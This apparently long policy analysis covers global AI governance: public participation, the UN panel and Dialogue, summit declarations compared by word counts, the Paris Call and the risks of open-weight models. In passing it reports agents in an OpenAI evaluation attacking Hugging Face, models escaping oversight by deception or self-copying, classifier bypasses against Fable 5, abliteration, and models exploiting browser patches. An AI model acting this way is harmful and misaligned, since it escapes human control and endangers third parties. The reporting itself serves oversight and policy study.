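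These answers are useful to a company designing a chatbot, but Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues put the forums at level 1 for this reason. They say Anthropic's experiment also arguably reached level 1, and would have reached level 2 if the company had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles in advance. The same exercise could have reached level 3 if the company had made a binding promise to adopt the outcome.

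The practical results have been modest. Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on making its models accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution of its commercial models. OpenAI paid for outside experiments through a grant programme, and Google DeepMind ran its own project, STELA. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its written rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It adopted some of the changes those views implied, but decided itself which ones.

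### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks moving further up such a scale would often be a mistake. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he gives five reasons to oppose the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich argues, first, that the demand for a public say in decisions about AI rests on weak grounds, because these decisions do not need democratic legitimation in the way its supporters assume. A law coerces everyone it covers, but a company's choice of principles for a chatbot does not obviously do so. Second, legislatures, regulators and courts already govern much of what AI does, so new forums would duplicate them. Third, participation takes time and money, and this burden can itself be unjust. He also argues that public participation is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the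 injustices that motivate it. For example, a hiring program that turns away disabled applicants needs correcting even if most people are content with it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than involve the public more widely and deeply.

Selection by lot weakens the objection about cost. In the imagined assembly on Muse Spark Open, 500 paid members would do the work and nobody else would have to take part. Ovadya and colleagues also say the case for a public process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out and the effects are serious enough to justify the expense. Decisions about a chatbot's tone would rarely qualify, but decisions about the safety standard a powerful model must meet before release probably would.

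The objection about duplication is harder to answer. Ovadya and colleagues reply that developers know more than regulators and act faster, and that some governments are themselves undemocratic. Neither point is decisive, because a regulator can demand information, and an assembly run by a company is an odd remedy for an undemocratic government. Their best reply is that national regulators don't give people in other countries a say. A Kenyan farmer who uses an American model can't vote for the United States Congress, so she would gain nothing from a more democratic regulator in Washington. Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions is sensible within a country that can regulate the developers, but most people who use AI live elsewhere. Their governments would have to represent them internationally, and until recently most of those governments had no forum for doing so.

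### Governments without a seat

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN, including the declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South and making up about 60% of the UN's members, had joined none.

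A new count would show wider participation now that some 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi text, but joining a declaration does not prove that a country influenced it. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was still raising the grievance in September 2026, when she told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had too little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes the chair of that month's General Assembly debate, who said 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

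In response, the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and an independent review. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent any government, company or the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

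The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual political meeting open to every UN member. Companies, researchers and civic groups also take part, and the panel must present its findings at each meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the panel as explicitly non-political and the Dialogue as the place for politics. This separation means that the scientists do not have to negotiate their findings, but also that no government has to act on them.

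The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva, and warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Alliancy's *Gouvernance mondiale de l'IA*, a French column on the report, adds that companies know far more about their models than anyone else, and that the methods for judging safety still come largely from the companies being assessed.

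### What the Geneva Dialogue agreed

The Dialogue's main product is an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The Dialogue was not meant to negotiate a treaty. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an official abstract from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging.

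The agreement is fairly specific about capacity. It lists gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions that determine which countries can "develop, govern and benefit from AI", and it calls for sustained investment to close them.

The agreement on safety is more limited. Under it, governments should weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, respect human rights and especially protect children from harm throughout the life of an AI system. These are real safety concerns, and child protection was one of the strongest themes in Geneva. The other two areas of agreement are AI's potential to support development and the need for international cooperation. As the UN's digital office describes them, none of the four areas includes a promise to test powerful models for severe risks or to report serious incidents.

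One of the Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but agreement was hard to reach. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that this difficulty comes with including everyone, because the breadth that gives the UN legitimacy makes it harder to settle anything beyond the lowest common denominator. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, that week called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

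In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Chatham House places its hopes in a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared minimum standards for safety. It accepts that this would not reduce American and Chinese dominance. The dialogue could still help smaller countries bargain together, giving most of them more influence than they have alone.

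### Whether governments speak for their citizens

Giving every government a say in decisions about AI does not ensure that citizens have one. This is obvious in one-party states, but the consultations before Geneva suggest that the problem may be wider. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. According to EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. If governments negotiate the agreement, one would expect it to be specific about capacity building and vague about severe risks.

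This doesn't prove that governments misjudge their citizens, because the people and organisations that wrote to the UN were self-selected, which Seger and colleagues consider a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A safety researcher in London is more likely to make a submission than a farmer in Malawi, who might well rank a working internet connection above capacity building or safety. To find out what citizens want, someone would have to ask a representative sample of the world's population, as Meta's forums did on a smaller scale and a narrower subject.

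National statements also differed over citizens' rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. Japan's statement also left human rights out, so the division is not simply between democracies and autocracies. The three scholars think the most promising common ground is universal access to AI, with governments able to set conditions on it.

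Civic groups have tried to fill the gap, with limited success. Before the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative, which works on technology and human rights, and a research centre at National Law University Delhi organised discussions on four continents. Mago and Tewari write in *Insights Document*, their summary of the discussions, that "participation does not always translate into power". They say many groups from the Global South could offer advice but had little influence over agendas, rules or outcomes. They were describing AI governance in general and wrote before the summit opened. But the summit's declaration leaves civic groups no decision to make, and it gives no reason to think the summit was an exception.

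Civic groups attended the Dialogue in Geneva, and the co-chairs spoke at a follow-up session for them. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants there wanted more openness about who shapes the agenda, and a role for affected communities beyond "symbolic participation". CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a joint report in which several coalitions asked for help with visas for people from the Global South, speaking slots for civic groups from developing countries, and at least two weeks' notice for speakers. The need to make such basic requests suggests that even attending was difficult, let alone influencing the result.

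The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to include bans on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas of agreement contains such a ban.

Companies were better represented at a separate event in Geneva that week. After the Dialogue, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission to widen access and build trust. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or universities, according to Stokel-Walker. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed an open letter of protest, said groups that work with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

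The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, in time for a UN review in September 2027. Civic groups and companies can submit their views, but governments will decide what is agreed, because the mandate calls for "intergovernmental consultations".

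## Whether the access agenda pushed safety out of the summit texts

Safety can disappear from a summit declaration even if no government opposes it. People who claim that the access agenda has displaced safety commitments can point to the way summits work.

Leaders and ministers meet for a few days a year, and the time their officials spend on cheap processors or farming apps leaves less for testing frontier models. Safety was the subject of the whole summit at Bletchley Park, but one of seven subjects in New Delhi, where there was also an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors.

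Hosts also like to have many signatories. Almost any government can endorse cheaper AI, but a promise to test or halt models would create work for some governments and give them a reason to refuse. The Indian government delayed the release of the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer the subject of access, since they earn money when people adopt their products and rules can delay adoption. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the New Delhi declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". The United States had declined to endorse the Paris declaration a year earlier, and Kak took its support in New Delhi as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did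 little to protect the public.

Other critics agree with much of this. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) calls the commitments governments and companies made in New Delhi vague and focused on adoption, and says "democratization" has become a sales pitch. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) objects to "soft governance instruments" that bring industry and government closer together, and calls for binding prohibitions. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald, *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, says Bletchley came closest of the summits to producing concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies.

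These critics object to governments demanding too little of the industry, which can happen at a summit about safety as well as at one about access, so they are not simply asking for a return to Bletchley. The same column calls that summit "an exclusive affair", and Amnesty's main concern is human rights, not loss of control over frontier models.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all. He wants countries to build on them until they are legally binding. His view depends on the New Delhi text containing something to build on, which is best judged by comparing it with the earlier summit texts.

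### Counting the words

Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, who published the best-known comparison, count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. They are right that references declined overall, but the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only 4, 7, 2 and 0 times. The published figures for Bletchley and Paris match a count of "safe" and "safety", with or without "AI" in front. The same count gives 12 for Seoul, and the published 14 may include headings.

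The texts also differ in length, so the table gives occurrences per 1,000 words, with the raw count in brackets. The counts come from the official copies: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

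| Text and approximate length | Official list of signatories | "Safe", "safety" | "Risk" | "Secure", "security" | "Access", "accessible", "accessibility" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 (1,135 words) | 28 countries, EU | 13.2 (15) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 0.9 (1) |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 (680 words) | 10 countries, EU | 17.6 (12) | 5.9 (4) | 2.9 (2) | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 (800 words) | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 7.5 (6) | 1.3 (1) | 2.5 (2) | 1.3 (1) |
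| New Delhi, 2026 (890 words) | 90 countries, EU, IFAD | 0 | 0 | 4.5 (4) | 9.0 (8) |

By this measure Seoul had the densest safety language of the four, which the raw totals don't show. Use of "risk", by contrast, falls at every summit from Seoul onward, and the word is absent from the New Delhi text. Words for access are rare before New Delhi, although the Paris statement mentions "digital divides" three times, compared with once each in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. "Adoption" and "adopt" together occur another seven times in the New Delhi text.

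These word counts include some false hits. Both uses of "security" in the Bletchley text come from "food security" and "cybersecurity", and one of the seven uses of "adoption" in the New Delhi text concerns technical solutions to security problems. Even so, the first and last rows clearly show different priorities.

Signatory counts need care too, because commentators use them as evidence of consensus. Singh and colleagues give New Delhi 92 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), but the 92 already includes those two. For Seoul, they give a total of nine countries but name ten. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries for Paris, while the Canadian list has 58, including the Vatican. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year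 late, bringing the number of countries to 29.

With the totals corrected, the texts with fewer signatories have denser safety language. "Safe" and "safety" appear most often in the Seoul text, which had eleven signatories, followed by those from Bletchley (29), Paris (60) and New Delhi (92). Four documents from four different hosts can't establish a rule, but the order is what one would expect if hosts were giving up content to gain signatures.

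The governments that had signed the strongest safety language were also willing to endorse the New Delhi declaration, which has none, so it would be wrong to conclude that newcomers from poorer countries forced safety out. Of the 28 countries originally represented at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. So did all ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

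### What governments and companies promised

The most concrete promise at Bletchley was made in a statement separate from the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records this statement, made by the leaders of ten countries and the EU and by companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Singh and colleagues summarise it as an agreement that states would help test the next generation of models before deployment. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

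China, India, Brazil and Kenya were all at Bletchley but joined neither of these smaller groups. So even when safety was the theme, only a small, mostly rich minority of governments made specific promises about it. The wider group at Bletchley agreed to recognise risks and study them together. A fair comparison with New Delhi should therefore use a text that the wider group agreed to, and the best one is a second text from Seoul.

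Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Seoul ministerial statement the day after the leaders' declaration. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable absentee from Seoul, but it was absent only from the leaders' declaration. The ministers described severe risks in detail. A model might help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving its users, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of such models. They also planned to work with companies on thresholds, meaning the levels at which a risk becomes severe unless reduced.

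The same ministers also committed to easier access to "AI-related resources" for small companies, start-ups and universities. They promised education and capacity building to narrow the gaps between countries, and joint research with developing countries. Their text shows that access and safety can be covered together. It is longer than the New Delhi declaration and much more specific on both subjects, and it has almost as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration.

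The missing thresholds are better evidence for the displacement claim than any word count. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to produce any. In it, governments commend the earlier summits for their progress on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They put "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first in their list of priorities.

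The commitments that governments noted in Paris came from sixteen leading AI companies, which had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework for assessing severe risks, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit.

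The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Most of the signatories had therefore complied on paper, but several had not. Compliance in practice is harder to judge, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite them. OpenAI had a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident shows that a developer can publish a framework and still lose control of its agents, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise from Seoul.

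In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" without naming one. They also noted that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remains important, two years after many of the same governments had listed those aspects in Seoul. Thirteen companies, among them Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised evidence on jobs and productivity, and better testing of their models in neglected languages and cultures. The tests are meant to make models work well for more people and could benefit speakers of those languages a good deal, but no company promised to hold back a model that failed.

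All of these promises are voluntary, but they differ in whether anybody can tell when a company breaks them. A developer that signed in Seoul and published nothing had plainly failed to keep its promise. The New Delhi declaration's general recognition that industry-led measures are important doesn't commit a company to do anything. Russell is right that governments can turn voluntary promises into law, but the Seoul texts contain far more that they could write into law than the New Delhi declaration does.

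### Other explanations for the missing words

Governance and human rights disappeared from the summit texts along with safety between Paris and New Delhi. "Governance" occurs once in the Bletchley declaration, six times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi text. "Human rights" occurs three times, once, three times and never in the same four texts. The demand for access can't easily explain these losses, because governments mentioned safety, governance and human rights alongside access in Paris, and campaigners often defend access as a matter of rights.

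The change of government in Washington explains the changes in the summit texts better than the access agenda does. Under President Biden, the United States signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Seoul. Three weeks after President Trump took office, it refused to sign in Paris. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance attacked the European Union's approach to AI and social media, and foreign governments that were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Katz 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). The Paris statement already contained little on safety and emphasised access, but the American government still would not sign it. A year later it signed a text that contained nothing on governance, while its envoy told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

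The negotiations were private, so nobody outside them can say who removed which word. But the order of events suggests that the United States would sign only if the text left out governance, since language about access had not been enough to secure its signature in Paris.

Britain refused to sign in Paris for almost the opposite reason. It complained that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's dangers to national security, according to Singh and colleagues. In public, the prime minister's spokesman said only that the government hadn't been able to agree to every part of it. Britain then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer on security and omits governance. Perhaps the declaration's four mentions of security reassured it, or perhaps it did not want to refuse twice. Britain's endorsement doesn't fit the idea that only governments indifferent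 to safety would sign such a text.

Some of the missing safety vocabulary had been replaced with other terms. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Singh and colleagues, such institutes have broadened their scope from earlier concerns about bias and free speech, and now test models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A reader who searched for the word "safety" would think the institutes had closed, but they still do a large part of the work begun at Bletchley. The wording also changed at the India summit, where the working group on safety had proposed an AI Safety Commons but the declaration contains a Trusted AI Commons.

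But "security" can also mean protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure, which is quite different from protecting against dangerous models. In November 2026 the United States, India, Britain, Japan and six other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on secure supply chains for AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and protect ports, energy and computer networks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's term for AI.) A country could keep these promises without testing any models. The new vocabulary also doesn't explain why the word "risk" disappeared, since it is as useful to security officials as to safety researchers.

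The host's choice of theme is the best evidence for the claim that the access agenda displaced safety. The host writes the first agenda, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out before the summit that India had chosen "impact" as its theme where Britain had chosen safety. According to Singh and colleagues, India deliberately moved the discussion from frontier AI and its risks to practical uses, and did not push for safety to appear in the declaration. India chose the theme because of access, so the access agenda was part of the reason for the shift. But France, with India as co-host, had already moved away from safety in 2025 by broadening the agenda to include public-interest AI, work and energy use.

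Hosts don't decide alone, either. The AI Now Institute describes each summit as a "complex tussle" between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry's, during which the original vision of a safety summit became diluted.

The demand for access probably would not have removed safety from the summit texts without American opposition. Governments stopped putting safety commitments into summit declarations and wrote about access instead, but ministers in Seoul had already included both in one text, and the words that later disappeared were the ones Washington disliked. India wanted many signatories and a declaration about development, while the United States wanted no mention of governance. A text about access without rules suited both, and the demand for access made it easier to defend. On this account, Kak's reading of the American signature is largely right, though it concerns the terms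 on which governments agreed more than the goal of wider access.

### The Paris Call as a test

The meeting that President Macron convened on 9 November 2026 is a test of this reading. It took place outside the summit series, four months after the attack on Hugging Face and less than seven weeks after the UN Security Council met on the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting Paris Call opens with the aim of making AI both safe and "widely available to all". If wide access tended to crowd out safety, the rest of the text should have been about adoption.

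It leads instead to three commitments on safety. The fullest version is the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories promise much more in some passages than in others.

The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers loss of human control and misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so that people can compare them. They also agree to create a public repository, which could hold tests, risk assessments and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

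Under the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and credible evaluation by independent third parties. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to provide ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment addresses what happened over the summer, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations rather than serving customers. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

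These commitments are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that gives few outside evaluators access today could argue that it need not give access to more. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. Developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address it while keeping the benefits of open models, but promise no specific measure.

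The third commitment, on information sharing and early warning, is the least firm. Governments commit to confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Macron said afterwards that the participants had committed to sharing alerts after serious incidents. The commitment's heading is consistent with this, but the text under it sets no reporting obligation or deadline.

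Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, which supports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the text is too weak. The text is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because no developer promises to abandon a model whose risks it can't reduce. It goes further in other areas, including shutdown during internal use, whistleblower protection and responsibility for cross-border harm. Unlike in New Delhi, the signatories describe the severe risks they have in mind, and the text does not use the word "voluntary".

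The Paris Call also shows the limits of counting words. "Safe" and "safety" occur 6.8 times per 1,000 words, slightly less often than in the 2025 Paris statement, in which governments did not promise to test any model. "Risk" occurs 14.8 times, close to the rate at Bletchley. "Risk" is a better word to track than "safety" when following the summits by vocabulary.

### Several versions and a short list of names

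Canada and the Netherlands published different versions of the Paris Call within a day of each other. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation. It describes the list as open and still changing. The Dutch version, published the next morning, lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and all the civil-society signatories. Neither government explains the differences.

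The wording changed in at least one place. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch and Élysée versions add "verification". The addition is significant because verification would mean checking that developers do what they said they would. But the word appears in a list of shared concerns, not in any of the three commitments, so it gives inspectors no right to enter a laboratory.

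The nine countries on the later list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All except Bahrain and Sierra Leone had endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier. Evidently, these seven were either still interested in safety in February or regained their interest soon after the summer's incidents. A government's decision to sign a text that omits safety is therefore poor evidence of what it will sign elsewhere.

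The absences are more troubling. The United States, China and India have not signed, and neither have six of the ten countries that backed safety testing at Bletchley. The companies that have signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, but not Amazon, Google, Meta or xAI, which all joined the testing statement at Bletchley. The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI, so the promises cover only part of the industry that produces the risks, although OpenAI and Anthropic are an important part.

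The Paris Call is mixed evidence for the claim that the access agenda displaced safety. It shows that a text can promise both wide availability and shutdown mechanisms, as the ministers' statement in Seoul had already suggested. But its signatories promise little on access beyond making evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions. They pledge no money, computing power or training, so they never had to choose between funding access and funding safety. The Call also fits the pattern of the summit texts, since nine governments were able to agree on substance that a group of 90 could not.

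Some of the larger governments are discussing safety in even smaller groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American and Chinese officials would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA. In September, the two sides had discussed an emergency channel for serious incidents, but it wasn't yet working. A government can reject global rules on AI and still want safety talks with its main rival. This disadvantages countries like Kenya, which signed the ministers' statement in Seoul but has no seat in the US-China talks.

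Britain may take the discussion back to a bigger forum, the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His government presented cooperation on risk together with the hope of new treatments for cancer and dementia. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so Japan's signature shouldn't be read as support for common rules.

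### What is planned for Geneva

The Swiss government has set two priorities for the June 2027 summit: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The official programme therefore includes safety again, alongside an aim that any supporter of access could share. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, rejects the idea that responsible innovation and technological progress compete. He wants one of the main questions in Geneva to be how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*.

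It is still unclear what the Swiss mean by "safe". When Rösti spoke for some forty countries at the UN's Dialogue in July, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. These are serious, but they differ from the risks that ministers described in Seoul and that the signatories of the Paris Call have in mind. If the organisers leave out models that help with weapons or escape control, the summit could use the word "safe" again without restoring the earlier commitments.

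The format of the 2027 Geneva summit may help. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money, and that it hopes for partnerships, specific projects and joint roadmaps that last. Without leaders present, there is less need for a declaration that everyone can sign, and smaller groups of countries could agree on more. But officials seldom have the authority to make commitments that would burden their governments.

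The summit should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government plans to ask the private sector to contribute, which will give companies a chance to influence the summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports the government's assurance that sponsors will have no undue influence. Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who ran the research centre CERN until 2025, is in charge of carrying out the two priorities. She could make the assurance more convincing by publishing what each sponsor pays and by excluding AI companies that sponsor the summit from decisions about how much time it spends on testing their models.

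## Whether wider access to powerful models makes AI more or less safe

Summit declarations call for "access" to AI without specifying what people should get. A company can let people send questions to a powerful model, let them download it, or let specialists test it for faults. These arrangements carry different risks because they differ in who can stop misuse and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

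### Using, downloading and testing

When people use a model through a supplier's service, their requests pass through computers the supplier controls, so the supplier can refuse a request, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Anthropic checks requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a cyberattack. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who tricks them slightly will usually get only something harmless.

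These defences can fail. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses ordinary programming requests more often. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such tricks. But a supplier can repair a service while people are using it, or shut it down to stop further misuse.

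A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use, screen it with classifiers or ban users. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these safeguards all require control over access. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. A cloud company can police customers who run the model on its machines, but nobody can police people who run it on their own hardware.

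Access for testing reaches the fewest people. The developer gives the model to a government institute or to outside specialists, sometimes with the safeguards off, and can withdraw access at any time. The remaining dangers are theft and accidents like the one in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's own tests attacked Hugging Face.

Testing is also most useful before release. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, once the weights were public. By then the results could be used to warn defenders but could no longer affect the decision to publish. The American government's voluntary testing programme exempts open-weight models, even though developers cannot recall them once they are released.

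### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models have usually been closed, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can run similarly capable models without safeguards. AISI has estimated this lag for cyberattacks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated it for general capability. The table includes earlier and later figures from the summaries on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

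| Estimate | What researchers compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

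The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag seven or eight months. The private results may also be biased, because some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

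AISI based its July figures on two kinds of test. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or solving a cryptography problem, which ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse.

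The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model that does well there might still fail against a defended network such as a bank's. AISI also tested fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. But it did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The results cover only cyber capability and are not evidence of a lag in biology or persuasion.

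Open models' lag behind closed ones may have stopped shrinking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and the institute warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would follow. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together and found it the strongest open-weight model yet at cyberattacks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

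A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used these fixes to work out how to attack people who had not yet received them. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the fix points to the flaw, an attacker needs much less skill than someone searching from scratch. Software makers can shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help more than having models trail the frontier by another month or two.

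### A laboratory trial with novices

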